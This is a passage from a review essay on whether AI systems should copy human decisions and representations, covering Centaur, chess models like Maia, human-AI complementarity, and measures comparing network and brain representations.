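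Centaur played three tasks on its own. In the slot-machine task, it adapted only weakly after the reversal, and in some runs it never switched. Llama predicted choices less well than Centaur but played more like the comparison data, which came from a simple learning model, not people. In the second task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur didn't show this effect. In the third, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people have to work out an unstated sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur had not trained on this test and made far more errors than people do.

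Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the second task alone. It earned an average of 54.12 points, close to the human average of 52.78, and explored about as much as people did. The two studies used different statistics, and similar totals can come from different patterns of choices. Their findings on exploration are harder to reconcile.

Small errors can add up when a system that copies human decisions acts on its own. If it has a 1 percent chance at each step of doing something no person would do, it has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 steps without such an error. After the first error, it is responding to a history no person produced, so the human data may be a poor guide to the next step.

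### Prediction and explanation

Other critics think that even perfect predictions would not be enough. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that nobody has severely tested Centaur, that it lacks the basic limits of human cognition, and that predicting behavior successfully doesn't explain it. Bowers gave examples of the missing limits in a *Science* news story, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025). Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly recall about seven, and his team could prompt it to respond in one millisecond.

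*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the related argument that Centaur would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a mind had produced them, and calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) also disputes Centaur's generality. It argues that although psychologists see 160 different experiments in Psych-101, Centaur does the same task in all of them, continuing a story about somebody in an experiment.

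Binz accepts part of this. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet provide a theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but that he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories. The original study includes an example of how that might work.

1. People chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability.
2. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the transcripts and suggested a rule. People pick the product with more good ratings, and the most reliable expert breaks ties.
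3. The researchers scored this rule by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit, penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so much of what people did was predictable but not yet explained.
4. They looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In these, people had picked a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.
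5. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, which scored 71.7.

The final model predicts as well as Centaur, and people can understand how it works. This result counters the claim that a predictive model can't contribute to theory, although the researchers had to work out the explanation themselves.

For a developer who only wants a machine that chooses as people do, the lack of a theory may matter less than the 256 digits. People's limits shape their choices, and a copy without those limits may match those choices only in situations where the data happen to show the limits' effects.

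### Chat models as stand-ins for people

Many researchers use ordinary chat models as simulated participants without training them on human choices. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared such models' answers with a large set of human decisions about gambles. When the models predicted or simulated people's choices, their answers matched the option with the highest average payoff more closely than people's real choices did.

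In one example from Psych-101, a person could take 3 points for certain or an 80 percent chance of 4 points. The second option is worth 3.2 points on average, so a model that assumes people maximise their average payoff would predict that the person would gamble, but the person took the 3 points.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) suggests that newer chat models haven't solved the wider problem. The researchers collected a larger data set, Psych-201, with almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. They used it to compare base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The assistants predicted people's responses less well than their base models in almost every comparison.

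The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These gaps are small but have been growing. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people.

The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human rules of thumb and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This fits the earlier finding about gambles, though the new study didn't test directly whether the models predict more rational behavior than people show. It also covered only three families of open models, so the largest commercial systems might behave differently.

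Giving a model details about the person it was imitating didn't help much. When the researchers added a participant's age, nationality, education and similar details to the prompt, predictions of that person's choices changed by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. A model prompted this way could still produce a realistic spread of answers for a whole population, but it would predict a particular person's choices poorly.

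### Chess at a human level

Researchers can easily separate playing well from playing like a person in chess, because players have numerical ratings and websites store millions of their games. The best engines beat every human player, and their games may contain ideas worth teaching to grandmasters, but the engines are not very good at predicting an amateur's next move.

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained a chess network called Maia to predict the move a person played instead of the best move. They made separate versions for different player ratings, and each was most accurate for players near its own level. At best, these versions matched just over half of people's moves, well ahead of the standard engines. A strong engine can be weakened by making it look fewer moves ahead, but its mistakes aren't the ones that people at that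 level tend to make.

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with a single model that takes the players' ratings as input, which makes its predictions more consistent from one skill level to the next. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* copied individual players by fine-tuning a version of Maia on each player's games, and these versions predicted that player's moves better than the general model did. A person's past decisions seem to be much more informative about their next one than the age or nationality used in personas, at least when there are many games to learn from.

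A system that plays like an amateur is not necessarily the best partner for one. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade and colleagues (2024) studied two forms of team chess in which a strong and a weak player share a side. In one, a coin toss determines who makes the next move. In the other, the strong player names a type of piece and the weak player chooses a move for a piece of that type.

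An ordinary engine plans as if it will make all of its side's later moves, so it can lead the team into positions that its partner can't handle. Hamade and colleagues built engines that allow for the partner's mistakes, for example by using Maia to predict the partner's moves while searching ahead. In the team games, these engines did better than a leading conventional engine, despite being weaker at normal chess. Maia simulated the weak players, so the result depends on how closely it imitates real amateurs.

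The better partner in this case uses a copy of human decisions to anticipate the person, then chooses its own move instead of deciding as a person would.

### Cooking with a model of the other cook

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah, Ho and colleagues (2019) found the same use for copied decisions in a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. Developers often train game-playing agents by having them play with copies of themselves. In a narrow ring-shaped kitchen, two such agents might both learn to walk clockwise. They would work well together but get stuck when a person came the other way.

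Carroll and colleagues trained a simple model to imitate human play, then trained agents with that model as their partner. Agents that had trained only by playing with themselves did very well together, but when paired with the human model, they did significantly worse than the agents trained with it. The same pattern appeared less strongly when the partners were real people. The agents trained with the human model did better mainly because they adapted to what their partner was doing. A planning program benefited from a human model only when it had the exact model of its partner, which nobody has for a real person.

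Training can prepare an agent for human play without copying it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to cope with partners who follow deliberately different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with this agent than the 3.25 they averaged with an expert human partner. It was the only method in the comparison to do so, though the statistical evidence was borderline (p = 0.045).

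Training an AI agent with varied partners helps only if their preferences include those that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with a varied group of partners who were all trying to maximise the score. When it met a person who wanted to make tomato soup, it kept adding onions and ruined the order. The paper proposes adding training partners with preferences that lower their score, as human preferences often do.

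### Beyond the recorded choices

Copying has a clear advantage over approaches that work through representations, because developers train the system on the behaviour they want and can measure directly how often it makes the human choice. The target includes people's biases, mistakes and disagreements, so developers don't have to list them in advance. Relatively small models are enough for the kinds of task in the data. Oh and Gobet compared eight models of between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters on new participants in Psych-101, and the models' negative log-likelihoods differed by at most 0.028.

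On 18 experiments that were not in the training data, the same eight models differed by 0.244. Only three of the fourteen models beat the best base model not trained on human choices, whereas all fourteen had done so on Psych-101. Centaur did better than its base model on new tasks from Psych-201, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.10. So training on human choices can help with unfamiliar tasks, but we can't tell how much from good results on familiar ones.

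Even these unfamiliar tasks were psychology experiments, usually with clear instructions and a few possible answers. A household robot would face situations much less like the model's training data. Psych-101 also draws heavily on people from rich Western countries, and people elsewhere may respond quite differently to something like a lizard in the kitchen. The dataset also leaves out anything researchers can't express in text.

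The records will also include choices that nobody wants a machine to repeat. Some people step on lizards, and a robot that copied people perfectly would step on them about as often. To make the robot copy only the choices that people would defend afterwards, developers also need to know how people judge their choices.

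## The view that human likeness is the wrong goal

On this view, developers should aim for machines that are accurate and useful, and similarity to people matters only where it serves that aim. If a family wrongly believes that house lizards are venomous, a robot that also represents them as venomous is more like the family but less useful to it.

### Copying people's mistakes

Human judgements contain prejudice, contradiction and error, and a model trained on them can learn these too. Muttenthaler and colleagues, who trained vision models on human similarity judgements in AligNet, concede that human judgement is "full of flaws, intrinsic contradictions and discrepancies" and that perfect alignment with it may not always be desirable. They suggest looking for ways to learn from human knowledge without adopting human imperfections.

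Whether anyone can separate the two depends partly on the kind of mistake. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong 16 percent of the time. If a shared false belief makes them all wrong together, the majority is wrong 30 percent of the time, as often as one person. AligNet learns from the pooled answers of many people, so it should lose many individual mistakes but keep the ones people share.

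To remove shared errors, developers need a standard other than human opinion. They have one for factual questions, such as whether a lizard is venomous. AligNet made most models better at labelling photographs, which shows that useful human knowledge carried over, but not that human flaws were left out. Similarity often has no right answer. Someone who groups lizards with snakes rather than dogs hasn't made a mistake. People who change their choice of odd one out after seeing a picture of a deer are responding sensibly to context, so a filter that removed every inconsistency would also remove some knowledge. Moral judgements are harder still, because people would have to supply both the standard and the data.

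### Whose representations to copy

Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may vary systematically between individuals and cultures, so a developer who wants human-like representations has to choose which people to model them on. Sucholutsky and colleagues warn that this choice can introduce biases, especially if developers make it without noticing.

People often disagree even on simple questions about pictures. On the coarse and fine triplets in Levels, their answers differed from the majority's more than a third of the time. A model trained on majority answers learns to reject the minority's answer in each of these cases. But some of this disagreement may be noise, since a person might answer differently the next day. Researchers would have to ask the same people again to find out how much of it reflects lasting differences.

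Differences in expertise can also affect whom a developer should copy. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* gave physicians 40 cases. Most senior physicians correctly diagnosed seven cases that most intermediate physicians missed, and the reverse never happened. A developer would have good reason to copy the senior physicians, but there is no comparable expert on whether a lizard may stay in the kitchen.

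Developers don't have to choose between copying one person and averaging everybody. Psychologists have studied individual differences since the 1970s with a method called INDSCAL, which Sucholutsky and colleagues mention in their review. It gives everyone the same dimensions but lets each person weight them differently. For person $k$, the distance between items $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij}^{(k)} = \sqrt{\sum_m w_{km}\,(x_{im} - x_{jm})^2}$$

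where $x_{im}$ is the position of item $i$ on dimension $m$ and $w_{km}$ is the weight that person $k$ gives to that dimension. Suppose a lizard and a plastic lizard differ by 3 in how alive they are and by 1 in how they look. For a parent with weights of 1 and 0.1, the distance is about 3.0. For a toddler with the weights reversed, it is about 1.4.

This works only for people who use the same features, even if they weight them differently. It also doesn't settle conflicts. If the parent and the toddler want different things done with the lizard, someone still has to decide whose weights the robot should use.

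### Why it can help to make different mistakes

Many studies find that people do better with AI advice than without it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this is often because the AI was more accurate than they were, so they could have improved by always following it. Complementarity is a stricter test, which requires a person and an AI together to do better than either alone.

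Suppose a person and a machine each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly.

| | Both right | Only person right | Only machine right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical errors | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Independent errors | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Suppose a person and a machine are each right in 80 of 100 cases. The machine adds nothing if it makes the same errors as the person. If their errors are independent, someone who always knew which of them to trust would get 96 right. Tossing a coin whenever they disagreed would get only 80 right, so improving on either one alone also requires some sign of who is right.

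Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, used each side's confidence as that sign. In their model, the person and the machine each give every possible label a hidden score. The correct label scores higher by $a$ on average, with random variation of size $\sigma$. The correlation between the person's scores and the machine's, once the correct label is taken into account, is $\rho$. If the two are equally able, the strength of their combined evidence is

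$$r = \frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

The chance that the correct label comes out on top of $L$ possible labels is

$$A = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi(x)^{L-1}\,\phi(x-r)\,dx$$

where $\phi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of it below $x$. With two labels, this simplifies to $\Phi(r/\sqrt{2})$. If each member of the pair is right 80 percent of the time alone, the formula gives these results.

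| Correlation $\rho$ | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80.0% |
| 0.7 | 81.9% |
| 0.4 | 84.3% |
| 0.0 | 88.3% |

The middle two rows are close to what Steyvers and colleagues found when 145 people and five image networks classified distorted photographs. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people, 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, and only about 0.4 between a person and a network. A person could therefore gain more from a network than from a second person of the same ability. Sometimes this was true even when the network was less accurate than the person, as long as the two were fairly close in accuracy.

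On the most distorted pictures, combining only the labels gave 63.6 percent accuracy. Adding both sides' confidence and a correction for their typical mistakes raised this to 74.8 percent.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be as independent as possible from human judgement, and point out that this conflicts with the goal of building models that mimic human processing. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models, where errors correlated at 0.41 between people and a model and at 0.60 between two models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows that if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, the person can use its predictions in a way that guarantees an improvement on average.

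This is a strong argument against copying human decisions but a weaker one against human-like representations, because Steyvers and colleagues measured the correlation between scores, not between internal representations. A model could organise animals as people do and still make different mistakes about particular photographs.

### What happens when people use the advice

In the Steyvers study, a program combined the two sets of answers, so nobody had to decide whether to trust the machine. In practice, a person usually sees the advice and makes the final choice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, most of which worked this way. They report differences as Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

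| Comparison | Hedges' $g$ |
|---|---|
| Combination against person alone | 0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – in tasks that involve choosing an option | −0.27 |
| – in tasks that involve creating something | 0.19 |
| – when the person is better alone | 0.46 |
| – when the AI is better alone | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Their two examples come from the same set of experiments. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the combination 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent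 and the combination 69 percent.

These results show that an opportunity to correct each other isn't enough if people can't tell when to take it. The analysis didn't compare human-like machines with different ones, so the results aren't evidence that human-like machines are better.

Medical studies suggest the same. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used a program to combine physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models, including GPT-4. The mixed groups did better than groups of only physicians or only models. Four of the five models did better than the average physician, but when a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had included it 30 to 38 percent of the time.

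The gain was much smaller when physicians used a model themselves. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

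People may also have less to add as models improve. In the study of rare diseases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right diagnosis in 36 of the 40 cases. These included every case that most of the physicians got right before seeing its answers. Its advice raised the number of cases that most senior physicians got right from 23 to 33, still below the model's own score. The physicians and the model made different mistakes, but nearly all the useful corrections came from the model. One set of rare diseases can't show how often this happens elsewhere.

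A newer analysis gives more hope for combining people and AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the Vaccaro analysis and found that only ten told participants, in some conditions, whether their answers were right. When people got explanations of the AI's advice but no such feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone ($g$ = −0.31). When they got both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), though its uncertainty range included zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about the studies that gave it could explain the difference.

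### Agreement as a way to earn trust

People may ignore a machine that disagrees with them too often. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model a person who follows their own judgement when confident and sometimes follows the machine when unsure. Let $D$ be how often the machine disagrees with them in cases where they feel confident. They follow its advice in the other cases with probability $1-D$, so their error rate in those cases is

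$$(1-D)\,e_M + D\,e_H$$

where $e_M$ and $e_H$ are the machine's and the person's own error rates when the person is unsure.

Suppose that when a person is unsure, their own judgement is wrong 40 percent of the time and the machine's is wrong 10 percent of the time. Suppose also that they reject the machine's advice in these cases as often as it disagrees with their confident judgements. If it disagrees with 30 percent of those judgements, they end up wrong 19 percent of the time when unsure. If it disagrees with only 5 percent, they are wrong 11.5 percent of the time. But if training the machine to agree more often also raises its error rate to 25 percent, the person's error rate rises to about 26 percent.

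Amin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no single model can be best at both agreeing with a person and correcting them. They propose using two models, one that imitates the person when the person is likely to be confident and one that aims for accuracy when the person is likely to be unsure. This increased the accuracy of the combination by up to 9 percent over a standard model, on a benchmark built from real data about people's accuracy and confidence.

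In their theory, agreeing with a confident person who is wrong does no harm, because that person would have ignored the advice anyway. But a real person might listen, and someone about to step on a harmless lizard most needs to hear that it is harmless when they are sure it is venomous. People may be more open to disagreement than the theory assumes. According to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, people make more use of advice that complements their own expertise, though they don't always trust the adviser more.

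### Mistaken for a person, or trusted too much

Sucholutsky and colleagues warn that greater representational alignment could make it harder for people to tell a model's outputs from a person's. That could make impersonation easier, or lead someone to assume that a machine understands them as a friend would. They raise this as a possible risk, not an experimental finding. Developers could reduce the risk without changing the machine's internal representations, by clearly labelling what it produces or giving it an obviously artificial voice. Labels won't help much against deliberate deception, though, since the deceiver can remove them.

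A machine that agrees with people for the wrong reasons can also make them overconfident. Suppose a person and a machine are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and they agree. If their errors are independent, the odds that they are right are 16 to 1 (4 × 4 to 1), a probability of about 94 percent. If the machine exactly copies the person's judgement, its agreement adds no evidence, so the probability is still 80 percent. Someone who doesn't know the machine is a copy might believe the higher figure.

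*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect. In its mathematical model, the outcome depends on how capable the AI is and how much its information overlaps with the person's. The person and AI may do best together, but in other cases the AI does better alone, or the person would have done better without it. Training people to allow for the overlap may widen the range of cases in which the two do best together. A human-like machine can therefore still be a useful adviser, provided people don't treat its advice as an independent second opinion.

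### Translating between different representations

Researchers could leave a machine's representations as they are and teach people the useful parts, instead of making the representations more human. They have tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between the program's internal representations and human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for the program's concepts that people don't have.

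1. **Find candidates.** AlphaZero considers many possible sequences of moves before choosing one. The researchers compared its internal activity along a chosen sequence with its activity along worse ones. They looked for a direction in that activity, involving as few units as possible, that separated the good sequence from the others. Each such direction was a candidate concept.
2. **Check that it can be taught.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
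3. **Check that it is new.** They tried to reconstruct each concept from AlphaZero's activity on grandmasters' games, and then from its activity on its own games. They kept a concept only if its own games consistently gave the better match, which removed another 27.1 percent of those left.
4. **Teach people.** Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no names or explanations for the concepts, and tried new puzzles based on the same ones.

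| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 percent. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and still come out ahead. Chess players already knew the individual ideas, but the combination was surprising.

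Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. Still, these results are good evidence that people can learn from a machine without making it think more like them.

The method has limits as an alternative to human likeness. It discards concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero couldn't learn, and the people who learned from it were among the best chess players in the world. Chess also has clear rules and a winner, so it is easy to check whether an unfamiliar idea works. A family would find it much harder to check a robot's unfamiliar idea about what to do with a lizard in their kitchen.

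Katherine Collins and colleagues proposed a broader form of cooperation in 2024, in which machines are partners in thought that learn and think with people. Sucholutsky and colleagues expect representational alignment to be especially useful for designing such partners. A partner would need a good model of how the person sees a problem, much as the chess engines in the team games predicted their weaker partner's moves, but it could still work out its own answer using representations that differ from the person's.

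## Do similar representations mean similar reasoning and decisions?

Anyone who wants machines to have human-like representations so that they will behave in human-compatible ways has to assume that similar representations come with similar behavior. Sucholutsky and colleagues conclude in their review that similar representations are neither necessary nor sufficient for similar outputs. For example, two systems may encode a picture similarly at an early stage of processing but diverge later.

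The review still treats representational alignment as a possible tool for aligning behaviour. A system's initial representations limit what it will learn to output, and learning to produce those outputs then changes its representations. The strength of this link depends on the systems, the task and the measure, so researchers have to test it.

### Identical scores from different features

Suppose a developer compares two networks on photographs of three reptiles and three leaves. Network A has a single unit that switches on for animals, and network B has one that switches on for anything scaly. All the reptiles are scaly and none of the leaves are, so both networks give each photograph the same value. Their dissimilarity matrices are identical, and both RSA and CKA give a perfect score of 1.

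The developer then tries four items that separate being an animal from being scaly.

| Item | Network A (animal) | Network B (scaly) |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 1 | 1 |
| Frog | 1 | 0 |
| Crocodile-skin handbag | 0 | 1 |
| Leaf | 0 | 0 |

On these items, the correlation between the two networks' dissimilarity matrices is −0.5 and their linear CKA is 0, although neither network has changed. A household robot that relied on network B would carry the handbag outside and might step on the frog.

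Real photographs contain many confounds like this. Objects with a given shape usually have a particular texture, so a person who recognises objects by shape and a network that recognises them by texture can look well aligned. Sucholutsky and colleagues cite Marin Dujmović and colleagues (2022), among others, on how confounded features can lead researchers to overestimate alignment. Jeffrey Bowers, one of Centaur's critics, has pressed with his colleagues for controlled experiments that vary one feature at a time.

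Controlled pictures can also mislead if they are too simple. Scientists first studied retinal nerve cells with bars and gratings, and only later found that some of these cells respond to an object moving against a moving background. The review therefore recommends using both natural and controlled items, and testing on categories that were not used to fit the comparison. Researchers can also search for the items on which two models disagree most, called controversial stimuli, and show them to people. For networks A and B, the handbag and the frog are controversial stimuli.

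### Different scores from identical behaviour

Now suppose network A gains a second unit, which responds to scales three times as strongly as the existing unit responds to animals. No later stage of the network uses the new unit, so all of the network's decisions stay the same. On the four items above, its linear CKA with its former self is nevertheless only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+3^4}} \approx 0.11$$

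Its CKA with network B is

$$\frac{3^2}{\sqrt{1+3^4}} \approx 0.99$$

The altered network therefore looks almost identical to one that decides differently about the frog and the handbag, and very unlike one that makes all the same decisions. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari and colleagues did something similar with real networks, changing their CKA scores considerably with little effect on what the networks did.

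CKA gives the unused unit a lot of weight because the unit's activity varies so much. CKA can also give too little weight to a signal that matters. According to Sucholutsky and colleagues, a system can use two signals equally often even though one varies much less than the other, perhaps because of how the system learned. To find out which signals matter, researchers have to alter the system and see whether its behaviour changes.

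### Removing the parts that resemble the brain

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, did this with language models and pattern puzzles. People saw a row of seven icons that followed one of eight patterns, and picked the next icon from four options. For the pattern AAABAAA, the answer is B. The same puzzle in words could read "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", with the answer "risk".

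In an earlier study, 25 adults each worked on up to 400 of these puzzles while researchers recorded their eye movements and their EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp. The researchers took the 600 milliseconds of EEG after each time a person's eyes settled on an icon, and averaged the signals from 17 electrodes at the front of the head to get a typical waveform for each pattern. They then compared the waveforms to produce a dissimilarity matrix with 28 pairs of patterns.

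Pinier and colleagues then gave a text version, with three solved examples, to 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They assigned three scores to each of the models' attention heads, components that collect information from earlier words and pass it on.

- **Brain score.** This is the rank correlation between the head's dissimilarity matrix for the eight patterns and the human one.
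- **Patching score.** The researchers scrambled the prompt so that the pattern was lost, then inserted the head's output from an intact prompt. The score is how much this raised the probability of the right answer.
- **Concept score.** This measures how consistently the head's output reflects the pattern when the puzzle changes from English words to German words or symbols, or from multiple choice to an open question.

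Heads with high brain scores were hardly more likely than others to have high patching scores, with an average correlation of 0.017 across the models. Brain scores correlated slightly more with concept scores, averaging 0.10, but that correlation ranged from −0.20 to 0.33.

In the main ablation test, Pinier and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero, starting from the top of each ranking, and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy after removing the same number of random heads. The table gives, for each ranking, the point where accuracy fell furthest below the random comparison, averaged over the 17 models.

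| Heads removed first | Extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest patching scores | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Highest concept scores | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Highest brain scores | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, about 2.4 percent of the total, cut accuracy from 71.5 percent to below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Removing the brain-like heads did more harm than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, but resemblance to the brain was a poor guide to which heads the models needed.

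Some of the most brain-like heads also attended to the positions where people looked. Pinier and colleagues use the term "novelty heads" for heads that attend to the one symbol that isn't repeated, such as the B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, these heads' attention to each position correlated with how long people looked at it (0.37 on average). Yet removing 800 novelty heads from Llama-3.1-70B lowered its accuracy only to 63.5 percent, while removing 800 random heads typically left it below 50 percent.

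The match with people's gaze is also confounded, because most of it came from the five patterns, out of eight, in which the unrepeated symbol is also the right answer. People may have looked at that symbol because it was unusual or because they had solved the puzzle. Either way, the models could attend to the same symbol as people and make little use of it.

The ablation doesn't settle whether models rely on brain-like heads. The human data are a single average signal, which may reflect how people inspected the icons as well as how they reasoned. With only 28 pairs, chance also has a large effect. Even if none of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B had any real relation to the human matrix, the top 20 would have brain scores above about 0.5, assuming the pairs are independent. This much chance in the ranking would make truly brain-like heads seem less important than they are. Removing a head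 may also do little damage because other heads do the same job. The study is good evidence against using this kind of brain score to find what a model relies on, but a better recording might pick out different heads.

Other interventions have linked brain-like activity to behaviour more closely. According to Pinier and colleagues, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained language models to predict brain activity badly, and the models then did worse on other tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) picked out units in language models with a method that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain. The models depended on these units, and the units' activity resembled brain activity more than that of random units did.

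Results for vision support the same conclusion. Sucholutsky and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Khosla and Wehbe trained image networks to predict fMRI responses in higher visual areas. After training, the networks classified pictures and judged similarity much as people do.

Training changes a whole network, so a training experiment can't show which part of the change affected behaviour. A language model trained to predict brain activity badly may simply have lost information about language that any competent system needs. Still, Khosla and Wehbe's result is hard to explain if brain-like representations have nothing to do with human-like judgements.

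### Predicting the network from the brain

Neuroscientists usually test a vision network by checking how well its activity predicts the responses of nerve cells. In a March 2026 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar also tried to predict the network's activity from the nerve cells' responses, which they call reverse predictivity.

To see why the direction of prediction matters, suppose a brain encodes whether something is an animal and whether it is scaly. A network has a unit for each of these and a third for the colour of the background, which is unrelated to the other two. The network's activity predicts everything the brain encodes, but the brain's activity predicts only two of the network's three units, or 67 percent on average. A test in the usual direction, from network to brain, would give the network a perfect score and would not detect the third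 unit, which might still affect the network's decisions.

According to SciTechDaily, the researchers used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of things such as bears, faces, cars and chairs, along with 300 drawings, outlines and other altered versions. The nerve-cell recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. In the usual test, the networks predicted the cells' responses about as well as Mineault describes. But the preprint, *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), reports that the cells' responses were clearly worse at predicting the activity of the networks' units.

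Electrodes sample only a small fraction of the cells in this region, so the brain might encode some of the "missing" features in unrecorded cells. The researchers found no such imbalance when they compared one monkey's recorded cells with another's, which makes this explanation less likely.

*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026), a later study, explains how to calculate such scores. For each unit in the network, researchers fit a regression from the recorded cells, then use it to predict the unit's response to new pictures. They correct the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual responses for noise, using the reliabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the two sets of responses. Reliability here means how well one half of the data agrees with the other half. The percentage of variance explained is

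$$100\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{q_1 q_2}}\right)^2$$

If $r$ is 0.6 and both reliabilities are 0.8, this gives 56 percent, compared with 36 percent without the correction. The study then labels the 20 percent of units that the brain predicts best "common" and the 20 percent it predicts worst "unique", so that researchers can examine the two groups separately.

Muzellec and Kar found that the parts of a network that aligned with the brain were also better at predicting human behaviour. This supports the idea that shared representations and shared behaviour go together, at least in object recognition. But part of a network can predict what people do while contributing little to what the network does. The novelty heads, for example, followed people's gaze but contributed little to what the language models did.

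Because of this asymmetry, a network can also score high in the usual direction even if much of it is unlike the brain. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) argues for always mapping in both directions, because researchers can do this with two real brains and should hold a model to the same test. For someone worried about surprising decisions, the units unique to the network may be more important to study.

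### Reasoning by rule and by content

Most of the evidence so far concerns how closely a network's activity resembles a brain's. Researchers have also tried to work out how language models solve reasoning problems, then compared those methods with the ones psychologists believe people use.

An old theory holds that people reason by manipulating symbols, much as algebra works with $x$ whatever number it stands for. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found something similar in Llama3-70B. They gave the model two short sequences of random words that followed the rule ABA or the rule ABB, then had it complete a third. Knowing the words' meanings didn't help, and the model was right 95 percent of the time. The researchers identified three stages in how the model did this.

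1. In early layers, some heads compare the words within each example and record the role that each word plays, A or B.
2. In middle layers, other heads use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next.
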